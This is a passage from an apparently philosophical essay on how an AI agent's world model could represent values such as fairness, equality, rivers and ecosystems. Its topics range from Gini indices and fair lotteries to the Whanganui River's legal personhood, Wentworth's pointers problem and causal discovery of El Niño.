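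Few people care only about equality. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at 199 and half at 200. A pure egalitarian prefers the first, but most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they prefer the second. Such a mixed value is not usually a sum over people either. One simple mixture is $\mu(1 - G)$, where $\mu$ is the average and $G$ is the Gini index. Suppose an agent can give Ann and Ben either (9, 15) or (10, 13).

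| Clara's holding | Score if Ann and Ben get (9, 15) | Score if they get (10, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 4.78 |
| 20 | 12.22 | 12.11 |

Which option is better depends on what Clara has, even though the choice doesn't affect her. In a sum over people, Clara's term would be the same for both options and cancel out.

Parfit thinks the natural scope of telic egalitarianism is everyone who ever lives, so telic egalitarians would think it bad if Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. An agent with this value could not judge a distribution without estimating how well off the dead were.

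### Levelling down, harms and complaints

Suppose a disaster reduces Ben and Clara to Ann's level, changing the holdings from (2, 10, 18) to (2, 2, 2). The Gini index falls to 0, so a telic egalitarian has to accept that the world has become better in one way, although Ben and Clara have lost most of what they had and Ann has gained nothing. The levelling-down objection is that nothing about the disaster is good. Egalitarians can still judge the disaster worse overall, since the mixture $\mu(1-G)$ falls from 6.44 to 2. Prioritarians avoid the objection because no term in their sum improves.

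One response is to identify someone who benefits from fairness. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that unfairness harms the person who suffers it. The good of a world can then be the sum of how well each person's life goes, provided that this harm counts in how well that person's life goes.

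As an illustration, suppose the three have equal claims, and each unit by which someone falls short of the average does $k$ units of harm:

$$g_i = x_i - k\,\max(0,\ \mu - x_i)$$

With $k = 1$, Ann's good in the unequal world is $2 - 8 = -6$, and the total is 22 instead of 30. The disaster removes the unfairness to Ann, so her good rises to 2. Levelling down therefore benefits somebody, contrary to the objection. But this requires believing that Ann is 8 units better off because her friends are ruined, even if she never hears of it. With $k = 4$, the disaster raises the total from −2 to 6, so the agent would cause it on purpose.

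Fairness does not fit case (a), even though the formula is a sum over people. Ann has 2 units in both worlds, but the harm to her differs because of what Ben and Clara have. *Treating Broome Fairly* makes the general point that, on Broome's view, whether one person is treated fairly depends on how others are treated. The harm to Ann is thus like "is the largest cube in the scene", an attribute that the three-way test excludes and that a slot for a single object cannot hold.

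Larry Temkin instead connects inequality to individuals through their complaints. On his account, a person who is worse off than others has a complaint, and the badness of inequality depends on everyone's complaints. The size of a complaint depends on the comparison. In (2, 10, 18), Ann's complaint is 8 if she compares herself with the average, 16 with the best-off person, and $8 + 16 = 24$ with everyone better off. Ben's complaint is 0, 8 or 8 respectively. With the third comparison, the complaints add up to 32, and dividing by $n^2\mu = 90$ gives the Gini index again. The index is therefore a scaled total of individual complaints, each of which refers to somebody else's entry.

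A complaint in Temkin's sense is not a loss of well-being, so levelling down removes Ann's complaint without benefiting her. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can still resist the objection, which relies on the idea that nothing can make a world worse unless it is worse for someone. He doubts this because many people would think it bad if the wicked fared better than saints, even if this were worse for nobody. The example allows for values that are not about anyone's good, but a critic can accept that desert is such a value and still deny that equality is.

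### Tossing a coin for a kidney

A doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally and have waited equally long. Many people think she should toss a coin instead of giving the kidney to Ann. This judgement conflicts with an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects according to the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

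In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility: Comment* (1967), Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of these axioms. The doctor's options are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Ben gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

If it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, then tossing a coin for it and giving it to one patient without a toss have equally good results however the coin lands. A principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance then implies that the two options are equally good. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer, and therefore better, has to reject that principle or describe the results differently.

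Broome takes the second course. "Ann gets the kidney by a fair procedure" and "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her" are different results, so the top left cell of the table is better than the one below it. For a world model, this moves fairness from case (b) to case (c), since the two worlds contain the same patients with the same kidneys. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in Broome's reply but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the results. Recording a coin toss would not be enough, because the coin might have had two heads. The record has to include Ben's chance of winning, even though he lost.

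Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, reject the axiom instead. They keep expected utility for individuals but require society to prefer a fair toss when people's interests conflict and the two results are equally good. Given some further conditions, they prove that social welfare must be a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. One function that satisfies their theorem here is

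$$W = u_1 + u_2 + u_1u_2$$

Giving Ann the kidney produces expected utilities (1, 0) and $W = 1$. A fair coin toss produces (½, ½) and $W = 1.25$. A biased coin with chances of one-third and two-thirds produces $W = 1.22$, whichever patient it favours.

The formula works before the toss. But once the coin has landed on heads, the expected utilities are (1, 0) again, so an agent that reapplied $W$ would prefer to toss again, and would keep tossing forever. To stop, it must remember that Ben has already had his chance.

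Bradley and Stefánsson try to explain the preference for a coin toss by how people value chances. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss totals 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one patient outright, so even a planner who only adds up what each person's prospect is worth would toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most popular theories of this kind support the toss only under rather arbitrary assumptions. Their own theory, on which people and planners can care about chances for their own sake, does better. But an object list of patients and kidneys doesn't contain chances, so the agent would still need to add them.

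Parfit describes a fair lottery as a case of purely procedural justice, meaning that justice requires only a certain way of acting. The reason for giving equal shares can also be procedural. A parent might divide a cake equally just to avoid favouritism. If she honestly tried to cut equal slices and one turned out smaller, avoiding favouritism would not require her to correct the result, but she would need to correct it if she believed that the children should have equal amounts.

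### Keeping track of turns

When the same people compete for a good repeatedly, taking turns can replace a coin flip, but somebody has to remember whose turn it is. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but the second plan seems fairer because early doses can prevent illness.

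Their framework has three components. A status function gives each person's or country's standing based on the history so far, such as how many doses they have received. An aggregation function turns the sequence of standings into a fairness score. A filter selects which times count toward the score, which could be only the end, every month, every step, or whenever the suppliers have delivered another million doses.

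Suppose the score at each point is the lower of the two countries' totals, one of the standard welfare functions that Alamdari and colleagues mention. Both plans score 40,000 at the end. If we check every month and add the scores, the first plan gets 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 and the second gets 100,000.

Such a sum doesn't record who was behind. If A is ahead in spring and B is equally far ahead in autumn, some people will think the two advantages cancel out. To represent this, Alamdari and colleagues add up over time how far each party is above or below the average. Under the first vaccine plan, B's figure is −40,000 and A's is +40,000, and a later period in B's favour could bring both to zero. The agent therefore needs a lasting entry for each country, just as it needs one for each sufferer if it cares about the separateness of persons.

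As with Markov rewards, the fix is to add memory to the world state. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory has the same limit here as a reward machine, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of doughnuts.

The added memory also slows learning, so their algorithm, FairQCM, learns more from each experience. After every real step, it works out what the step would have led to if the memory had been different, for example if Ben had already received two more doughnuts, and learns from these imagined steps as well. It can do this because the designers know how the memory changes. They proved that a simple version, which stores its estimates in a table, finds the best policy under standard conditions.

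They tested a neural-network version, FairQCM, in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The server chooses who gets the doughnut, which is wasted if that customer is absent. The score is $\sum_i \ln(1 + d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has had so far. This is a prioritarian sum, so the agent learns to take turns without a separate value for equality. Over ten runs of each method, FairQCM scored higher than agents that had the same memory but no imagined steps. It also beat a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past, although that network learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

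In a second test, a bank lent to two groups whose members started with different chances of repaying. The score was the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups received. FairQCM again did best, and all the methods reached the bank's target of a 10% profit. The memory contained only how many more loans one group had received than the other, which is all this score depends on. The doughnut score also depends on the totals, so the agent had to store them in full.

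The experiments were small, with five customers and four borrowers, and the designers supplied both the fairness score and the contents of the memory. Alamdari and colleagues write that they have explored only a small part of the possible scores, and that the framework still needs testing in practical settings with experts.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually counting older benefits for less, so that memory doesn't grow without limit as a process continues. Suppose each step multiplies a customer's remembered total by 0.9 and then adds any doughnut she has just received. The total can never exceed 10, however long the shop stays open, and a doughnut from 22 steps ago counts for about a tenth of a new one. Discounting also makes old wrongs count for less. That seems reasonable for doughnuts but much less so for stolen land,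 where a historical principle of justice may require the whole record.

### Standing as equals

Some egalitarians think that equality should not be judged by what people hold. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) criticises luck egalitarianism. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) summarises the aim of that view as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not choose or bring on themselves. Even this view requires the agent to know how people came to have what they have, as well as how much they have. If Ann has 2 units because lightning burned down her house, she has a claim to help that she would lack if she had gambled her money away.

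Anderson objects that this view abandons people whose own choices turn out badly and insults the people it helps. She imagines a state board that sends money to ugly and socially awkward people, with a letter regretting that others find them so unappealing. Her alternative, democratic equality, aims for a community in which people relate to one another as equals and nobody has to bow to anyone else.

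In two imaginary villages, Ann, Ben and Clara each have 10 units and are equally content. In one of the villages, custom lets Clara decide whom Ann and Ben may marry, and she has always approved their choices. The Gini index is 0 in both villages and the object lists are the same, so this is case (c). A record of events doesn't help much either, because Clara has never refused. The model needs links from Clara to Ann and to Ben that represent what she can do. It must also record that Ann and Ben have no such links to Clara, since two people with equal power over each other may still be equals.

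Relational egalitarians disagree about what such a model should contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), some require all members of a society to relate as equals, while others require this only of those who do relate to one another. Some care about people's dispositions to treat one another as equals, and others about whether anyone has the power to subordinate anyone else. Clara's village might meet the standard if only people's actual treatment of each other matters, but it fails if power matters.

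The difference between relations and holdings is clearest in Parfit's Divided World. Half of the world's people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. A telic egalitarian may prefer a world in which everyone is at 140, although the average is lower. Parfit suspects that people who object to inequality only within a single community are really objecting to injustice. A relational egalitarian can offer another explanation, that the equality she values can exist only between people who deal with each other. She still cares about holdings among people who do, because large fortunes can buy power over others.

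Her view has more difficulty with bad luck that involves no hierarchy. Suppose an illness leaves Ann at 2 while her neighbours are at 18, and they treat her with complete respect and consult her on everything. If her illness doesn't undermine her standing, relational equality alone gives them no reason to pay for her treatment. A prioritarian finds a reason in the 2 in Ann's own entry on the object list. In his reply to Anderson, Arneson defends a version of prioritarianism that also considers people's responsibility for their situation.

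## Rivers and ecosystems: masses, processes or wholes

Suppose Ann, Ben and Clara farm beside the same river and pump equal shares of its water until the bed is dry. The division is fair, but anyone who cared about the river has lost something, and what they have lost depends on what they thought the river was.

The ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that nobody can bathe in the same river twice because new water is always flowing in. W. V. Quine replies in *From a Logical Point of View* (1953) that a person can bathe in the same river twice, but in a different stage of it each time. He treats a river as a process through time, and a river stage as the part of it that exists at one moment.

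Quine's example is the Cayster, a river in ancient Lydia, now part of Turkey. Let $a$ be the river at one moment and $b$ the river two days later. Let $c$ be the water molecules that made up $a$, as they are two days later, when half are in the lower valley and the rest have spread through the Aegean Sea. Quine calls the relation between $a$ and $b$ river kinship, and the relation between $a$ and $c$ water kinship. At the first moment, the river and its water coincide, so a list of what exists then needs only one entry for both. Two days later, the same river is $b$, while the same water is $c$.

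Pointing at the river doesn't show which of the two you mean. Saying "this river" helps only a listener who already knows what a river is. With anyone else, you have to point on several dates and at several places along the stream until they guess the right grouping. An agent taught the word "river" from photographs of a single afternoon couldn't tell which of the two the word means either.

People also care about the channel (the bed and banks), which is not one of Quine's candidates. The water roughly matches Hayes's pieces of stuff, and the channel roughly matches his containers. The flow matches neither, because its water is always changing and it can move to a new bed.

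### Diverting, damming and refilling

Engineers might divert all of a river through a tunnel into the next valley, where it runs on to the sea. They might dam it and hold the water in a lake. Or, after a drought has emptied the river, they might refill it with water from somewhere else.

| What someone values | Diverting | Damming | Refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water now present | No loss, since the same water is in another place | A gain at first, since the water stays longer | No help, since the original water is gone |
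| The channel | The bed survives but is dry | The lake drowns the bed above the dam | Full restoration |
| The continuing flow | The flow goes on by another route | The flow stops or shrinks | The flow resumes after a gap |

The first row shows that hardly anyone who loves a river loves the particular water in it. An untouched river constantly carries its water away, so someone who valued that water would want a dam. For a farmer who needs only a certain amount of water, refilling the river fully makes up for the loss.

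The third row comes closest to what most people mean, but it leaves some cases open. Many rivers dry up every summer, and people still call the winter flow the same river. It is less clear whether a flow in the next valley, or one from a new source, would be the same river. Quine's river kinship doesn't decide these cases, because it presupposes that we can already recognise stages of one river. An agent that values the flow would need a rule for them, such as that the stages must share a source or lie along a connected course.

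Quine calls rivers "time-consuming objects", so a defender of object lists can list the river as an object that extends through time. That would answer the objection that a river is not an object, but the agent would still have to know what matters about the flow.

### The natural flow regime

River ecologists have a detailed answer. In 1997, N. LeRoy Poff and colleagues proposed that the health of a river depends on its natural flow regime, the long-term pattern of its flow without human interference. Managers had often settled for a minimum flow. Poff, in *Beyond the natural flow regime* (2017), explains that they should instead aim to restore a range of flows. Five features describe the pattern:

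- **Magnitude** is how much water passes a given point each second.
- **Frequency** is how often a flow of a given size occurs.
- **Duration** is how long such a flow lasts.
- **Timing** is when in the year it comes, and how predictably.
- **Rate of change** is how quickly the flow rises and falls.

All five come from one series of measurements, the discharge $Q(t)$. If $A$ is a cross-section of the river and $v$ is the speed of the water through it,

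$$Q(t) = \int_A v \, dA$$

A river's discharge is the volume of water that passes through a cross-section each second. It does not depend on which molecules pass or which object they belong to, and a wide, slow river can have the same discharge as a narrow, fast one. Yet a manager can state a complete goal in terms of discharge, such as a flood of a certain size for a certain number of weeks every spring.

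A river might carry 70 cubic metres a second in May and June, when the snow melts, and 10 during the rest of the year, for an average of about 20. One dam would release a steady 20 all year. Another would store the spring flood and release it in November and December. The river delivers the same amount of water each year with either dam or with none, so an agent that valued only the yearly amount would be indifferent between the three cases. The first dam removes the flood. The second changes only the flood's timing, keeping its size, frequency, duration and speed of rise, but fish that breed in response to the spring flood would lose their cue.

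Without discounting, a reward that depends only on the day's flow gives the natural river and the one with the winter flood the same return, $\sum_t r(Q_t)$, because both years contain the same daily flows in a different order. The agent can judge timing if its world state includes the date, rate of change if it remembers yesterday's flow, and duration if it counts the days since the water rose. As with Dan's promise, valuing events requires some memory of past events.

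Even a year of records is not enough to identify the regime, because a river that usually has a strong spring flood may have none in a dry year, so hydrologists estimate regimes from long records. A list of everything in the river on one March morning, including the speed of the water, would therefore leave the value open, which is case (c) of the three-way test.

A defender of objects can reply that the flow regime matters only because organisms depend on it. Poff's own explanation supports this. Over evolutionary time, species have adapted to the pattern of flow in their rivers, and they decline when people alter it. Restoring the flow also often brings no benefit where a river has lost its sediment or its temperature has changed. If the regime had value in itself, restoring it would be a success even in those rivers.

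Climate change makes the reply stronger. Using the natural regime as a reference assumed a stable climate, in which past averages described the future. Poff argues that restoring rivers to such a reference is no longer tenable. He expects managers to aim increasingly for resilience, which means keeping lasting ecological characteristics that society values even as the flow changes. The historical regime would still help them understand how a river responds.

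Someone who loves a mountain stream can value its flow for itself, even if the stream has no fish. If a computer-controlled dam reproduced the stream's natural discharge exactly, a person who loved wild water would probably still object. Her value would then be about what causes the pattern of flow, which the five features leave out.

### What an ecosystem is

An agent that aims to sustain a river's ecology needs to know what it is sustaining. Ecologists use "community" for the organisms that live together in a place. Arthur Tansley coined "ecosystem" in 1935 for those organisms together with their physical surroundings. Jonathan Newman, in *Communities and Ecosystems*, reports a review of 26 textbook definitions from the 1990s. Only one defined communities and ecosystems as organised wholes, thirteen mentioned interaction, and twelve merely told ecologists how to mark out a unit for study.

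Frederic Clements, an American botanist of the early twentieth century, compared a plant community to an organism that grows and matures. An agent that accepted this could give a forest its own entry, with an age and a state of health. Henry Gleason replied in 1926 that each species grows where conditions suit it, and that a forest is a place where several species happen to overlap. An agent that followed Gleason would need to record only the separate organisms and their locations. Gleason later moderated his position.

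Ecologists have tried to settle the dispute by studying how the mix of species changes along a gradient, such as a hillside that gets drier towards the top. If many species gave way to others at the same height, there would be a natural boundary, but if each species disappeared at a different height, any boundary would be arbitrary. According to Newman, most ecologists now accept that communities usually blend into one another, and treat them as more or less arbitrary units.

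Jay Odenbaugh, in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2007), argues that this evidence does not show that communities are unreal, because interaction, not a border, unites a community. Suppose species $w$ eats species $x$, and $x$ competes with species $y$. If a fourth species, $z$, grows in the same meadow but interacts with none of them, then $w$, $x$ and $y$ form a community and $z$ is outside it. In a graph that links interacting species, a community is a connected group of nodes. Species can thus overlap smoothly in space and still fall into definite groups. Odenbaugh accepts that, on this view, communities may be smaller and shorter-lived than ecologists have thought.

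However, the account needs a threshold for how strong an influence must be to count as an interaction. Newman diagrams a set of species from a field as two clusters connected by only one species. If that species died out, one community would become two, although every other organism was still there. If the faintest influence counts, most organisms in the field will belong to one community, and if only strong influences count, there may be many.

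The three views differ on what would be lost if every plant and animal in a meadow were moved into its own enclosure in a zoo. All the organisms would survive, so Gleason's grouping would lose only its location. Their interactions would stop, so Odenbaugh's community would no longer exist, and Clements would have to say that the larger organism they formed had died.

Another option is to identify an ecosystem by what passes through it. Newman compares a 30-year-old pine forest with a 135-year-old forest of maple and birch, which differ in how much nitrogen they store and how fast it moves between soil, roots and leaves. On this view, a forest is like Quine's river, since every tree could be replaced while the pattern continued. The view has the same problem of deciding how much change is too much. Newman asks whether a farmer who starts working a field uphill, sending extra nutrients into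 the forest, has created a new ecosystem.

### Whether the whole can have moral standing

Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist, argued in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that an action is right if it helps maintain "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", which for him included soil and water as well as plants and animals. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* cites this principle as the best-known statement of ethical holism, the view that the good of the whole takes precedence over the interests of its parts.

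J. Baird Callicott, in *How ecological collectives are morally considerable*, defends Leopold by changing the usual test for moral standing. Many philosophers look for a property that something must have to matter morally, such as reason or the capacity to suffer, and ecosystems have neither. Callicott starts instead from David Hume's theory that morality rests on feelings. Darwin explained how such feelings could have evolved in social animals, and Leopold extended them to the land. People already feel loyalty to groups as such, like their country, so they can feel it towards a forest. Callicott adds that a human body contains so many microbes that a person is an ecological collective too.

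The point about microbes shows that being a collective does not rule out moral standing, but not that a forest has any, since a person also has feelings and a forest, as far as anyone knows, does not. The argument from loyalty explains how people can come to care about ecosystems. It is less clear whether it gives people who feel no such loyalty a reason to care.

Holmes Rolston III gives a different argument in *Environmental Ethics* (1988). Each organism defends its own life and kind, whereas ecosystems, over long periods, produce new kinds. He thinks it would be strange to value the organisms and not the process that creates them. But we can value a vase for its own sake without valuing the kiln that way, so he needs a further reason to think that an ecosystem is more than a means.

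Tom Regan, who objected to utilitarians treating individuals as cups, makes a similar complaint about holism in *The Case for Animal Rights*. If only the biotic community matters, it could be right to kill a person to save a rare wildflower that contributed more to the community. Regan called this "environmental fascism". The objection is serious for any agent whose only goal is Leopold's principle. Callicott later answered that people belong to several communities at once, and that duties to family and humanity normally come before duties to the land. This removes the worst conclusions for people, but a warden may still shoot a deer because its herd is eating all the young trees.

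Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that ecosystems cannot have interests, because they have no goals. A plant has a goal, even though it has no feelings, because it bends towards the light and its ancestors survived by doing so. We can help or hinder that goal. The balance of an ecosystem is a by-product of what its animals do, though it can look just as purposeful. When rabbits multiply, foxes have more food and multiply too, the rabbits become scarce, and the numbers return towards the middle, but each fox is only feeding itself. For stability to be a goal of the ecosystem, natural selection would have to favour stable communities over unstable ones, but standard evolutionary theory explains adaptations at the level of individuals.

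Cahen's argument therefore depends on biology, and evidence of strong selection between communities would weaken it. Some ecologists also doubt that ecosystems are very stable. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* accepts much of this doubt but denies that ecosystems are "mere jumbles of self-sufficient individuals", since species adapt to one another and selection works against predators that wipe out their prey. These are relations between species, and they don't give the ecosystem a goal. Callicott and Rolston can still accept Cahen's conclusion, because neither loyalty nor the production of new species requires an ecosystem to have interests.

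Something can be valuable even if it cannot be wronged. *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman's reply to a group of ecologists who had affirmed the intrinsic value of ecosystems, compares ecosystems with paintings. Destroying a painting may wrong the people who love it, but it does not wrong the painting. If ecosystems have value only in this sense, our reasons to protect them depend on what people care about. If their value is to bind everyone, someone must explain its basis, and ecosystems lack the consciousness, interests and unified welfare that philosophers usually appeal to.

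Newman also argues that appealing to several kinds of objective value is not enough. He imagines a rainforest reserve whose managers forbid an Indigenous community to hunt there. If both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't settle which should give way. He is right, but the same problem arises between people. Ann and Ben both have claims to the one kidney, and their equal value doesn't settle who should get it.

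### The Whanganui River as a legal person

The law can create a new kind of person without settling this dispute, as it does with companies. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* did so as part of a settlement with the Whanganui iwi, or Māori tribes, over their historical claims to the river. The Act recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", comprising the river from the mountains to the sea and all its physical and metaphysical elements. It also declares Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.

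For most purposes, the Act defines the river as four things together:

1. the body of water that flows, "continuously or intermittently", from the headwaters to the Tasman Sea
2. the tributaries and other natural watercourses that flow into it
3. the lakes and wetlands connected with these, and the streams that feed them
4. the beds of all these waters

This definition includes all three earlier candidates. The flow may be intermittent, so a dry month does not end the river. The bed includes the soil beneath it, the plants attached to it, the space the water fills and the air above.

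Ownership is narrower. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the bed to Te Awa Tupua, with some exceptions, and forbids their sale while they remain part of the bed. If the river moves naturally onto certain Crown land, that land becomes Te Awa Tupua's, and land it leaves generally returns to the Crown. So the flow determines where the bed is. The NZ Herald describes a project, inspired by the Act, that applies a similar idea to river management. On its view, forcing rivers into fixed channels turns them into "zombie rivers", and it proposes giving them room to move.

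The transfer creates no property rights in the water. Nobody needs Te Awa Tupua's consent to take, dam or divert the water, although the authority that grants permits may treat the river's representatives as an affected party. Using the bed may require their consent. Existing permits remain in force. So although the river in the Act includes its flow, the owner's power to refuse applies mainly to the channel. The Act protects the flow by requiring officials to recognise and provide for the river's status when they act under some laws, and to have particular regard to it under others.

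Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people, acts and speaks for the river. One is nominated by the iwi with interests in the river and the other on behalf of the Crown. They must act in the interests of Te Awa Tupua and consistently with the four values that the Act lists as its essence. A separate strategy group of up to 17 members includes iwi, councils, environmental and tourism interests, and the electricity company Genesis Energy.

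Toni Collins and Shea Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, call the New Zealand Act the first legislation to declare a river a legal person. But the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, which tracks such laws, ranks the Whanganui second among rivers with legal rights, because Colombia's Constitutional Court had recognised the Atrato in November 2016. Five days after the Act, an Indian court recognised the Ganga and the Yamuna as living entities, but that ruling did not remain in force.

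Collins and Esterling argue that the Act does not fully repair past wrongs because it still excludes Māori ownership of fresh water. The Act's limits on rights in water remained in the version in force in August 2025. In November, Moana Ellis (2025) reported in *Groundbreaking law Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act wins global award* that the Act had nonetheless won an international prize. In 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* proposed to settle historical claims of the Whanganui hapū (kinship groups within the iwi) and included a clause on the effect of the 2017 Act.

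An entry for the river alone would omit one of the four values in the Act, even though a defender of object lists can point out that Parliament simply added such an entry. The value is "I am the River and the River is me", which the Act explains as an inalienable connection between the river and the iwi and hapū, and a responsibility for the river's well-being. The entry would omit this value because it belongs to the river and particular people together.

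### Relational values in conservation

Conservationists call values of this kind relational values. Kai Chan and colleagues argued in *Why Protect Nature?* (2016) that the usual choice between instrumental value, which nature has because it is useful to people, and intrinsic value misses much of what people care about. They proposed relational values as a third category, which lie in people's relationships with nature, and with one another through nature, and in the responsibilities that come with them. A farmer may look after her soil because that is what a good farmer does, even if she could earn more by exhausting it.

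IPBES, an international body that advises governments on biodiversity, adopted all three categories in its 2022 assessment of the values of nature. It counts care, reciprocity and a sense of place among relational values. It also describes several ways people understand their lives in relation to nature: living from it, with it, in it and as it. Living as nature is close to the third Whanganui value.

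Newman objects that relational values provide only reasons that depend on people's attitudes, so they can explain why a community fights for its river but not why a company from elsewhere must respect it. This is too strong, because not all reasons from relationships depend on present attitudes. Dan must return Clara's bicycle even if he has stopped caring about her, and the Act calls the connection with the Whanganui inalienable. But Newman is right that such a reason applies directly only to those in the relationship. The company's reason to leave the river alone is its duty to the people, much as a stranger owes it to Ann and Ben not to wreck their friendship.

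Another weakness of the relational category is that it mixes two questions. "Instrumental" and "intrinsic" describe why something matters, while "relational" describes what matters. A farmer's bond with her land could be useful to her, valuable for its own sake, or both, so calling it relational doesn't replace the other two labels. The term still helps a designer see that the model must contain a link between particular people and a particular place, along with its history.

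People's ties to a particular river matter when somebody offers compensation for damaging it. Suppose a company dams one river and removes a dam from another of the same length, restoring its full natural flow. An agent that valued only kilometres of free-flowing river would see no loss. But families who had fished the first river for generations would have lost it, and families along the second might not know theirs as a free-flowing river, because it had been dammed all their lives.

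## Variables and computations as alternatives to objects

A world model can consist of variables, which are quantities or conditions that can take different values. Some variables may describe objects, while others describe amounts, flows, relations or distributions. A river's discharge, for example, is a variable that doesn't belong to any object in the river. The designer still has to decide which variables to include and what each one stands for outside the model.

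### Values as functions of latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth considers an idealised person whose world model is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A few of these variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye, but most are latent, so the person has to infer them. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are all latent variables. Even a perfect video of a tree does not show where each of its atoms is. Wentworth claims that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. For example, Ann wants Ben to be happy, and the light reflected by his smile matters to her only as evidence of his happiness.

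She also cares about the variable's true value, not her estimate of it. She may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, although she will never find out. She can even value the happiness of strangers she will never think about. Her model allows this because she never has to calculate her total utility. To choose well, she only needs to know how it changes with the things her actions affect.

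An AI system that acts for Ann has its own model, with its own variables. Its predictions may be poor if it adopts her model, but if it keeps its own, that model may lack the variables on which her utility depends. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in hers. For someone who values the happiness of ghosts, probably no such functions exist. Trees are a more hopeful case, because examining one tree reveals something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern.

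Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a massacre in a remote country. People give a low rank to the few worlds whose pictures happen to show a mass grave on the news, and miss the massacre in the others. The system may then learn that they want massacres kept out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people can't foresee all the consequences of an action. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

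This formulation gives objects no special role. Utility takes variables as inputs, and a variable can be the position of a cup, the number of litres in a tank, whether Ann trusts Ben, whether Dan's promise is still pending, or the Gini index of a village. A list of objects has no entry for Ann's trust or Dan's promise, but a network of variables can have a node for each, as well as for the cup's position. Wentworth's examples are mostly things, such as rocks, trees and people, so the generality comes from the mathematics and not from his picture of what people value.

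The generality is also a weakness, because if anything can be a variable, then $V(w)$, the value of the whole world, can be one too, just as it could be written into a teapot's slot. The formulation therefore shows what kind of input a value can have, but not which variables a model should contain. An alternative to object lists needs a way to tell useful variables from arbitrary ones, and one candidate is to group conditions by their effects.

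### Finding El Niño without objects

During El Niño, which happens every three to seven years, the winds that push warm surface water westward across the Pacific weaken, and the sea off South America becomes unusually warm. El Niño has no surface and no parts that hold together. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, tested whether a program could find it in raw measurements without any record of when past episodes occurred.

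Their method treats two detailed conditions as the same if they have the same effects. Let $x$ be a map of the winds and $y$ a map of sea-surface temperatures, and let $man(x)$ mean that somebody sets the winds to $x$ from outside without directly changing anything else. Two wind maps belong to the same class if

$$P(y \mid man(x_1)) = P(y \mid man(x_2)) \quad \text{for every } y$$

Likewise, two temperature maps belong to the same class if every wind map makes them equally probable. Each class becomes one value of a macro-variable. The resulting wind variable is the coarsest summary of the winds that keeps all the information about their effects on temperature.

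Nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so Chalupka and colleagues used the observed probabilities $P(y \mid x)$ instead of the probabilities under intervention. These can differ: high and low barometer readings predict different weather, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The two readings therefore belong to the same causal class, even though they fall into separate observational classes. Members of the team had earlier proved that causal classes are almost always mergers of observational ones, so a program that learns from observation may draw unnecessary distinctions but should rarely miss one that matters causally.

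The data consisted of 13,140 wind maps and the matching temperature maps, covering 1979 to 2014. Each map gave weekly averages at 495 points along the equator. The program worked in four steps:

1. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. The program grouped together wind maps that led to similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map, it measured the distance to similar maps among those that had occurred with each group of winds. A short distance meant that such temperatures were common with those winds. Each temperature map thus received one number per wind group.
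4. It grouped together temperature maps with similar sets of numbers.

The second step is a shortcut that compares average temperatures, although the definition compares whole probability distributions. Two winds with the same average effect but different ranges of effects would therefore end up in one class. Chalupka and colleagues thought this was a smaller risk than estimating full distributions over maps with hundreds of points.

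They asked for four groups of winds and four of temperatures. In one temperature group, a tongue of warm water stretched westward from South America, and about 75% of its weeks were at least mild El Niño weeks by the usual threshold of 0.5°C above normal in a central region. In another, the tongue was cold, and about 85% of its weeks were at least mild La Niña weeks. The paper gives the share of strong El Niño weeks in the warm-tongue group as more than half in one passage and about a quarter in another. The warm tongue occurred only in weeks when winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and in about a quarter of those weeks.

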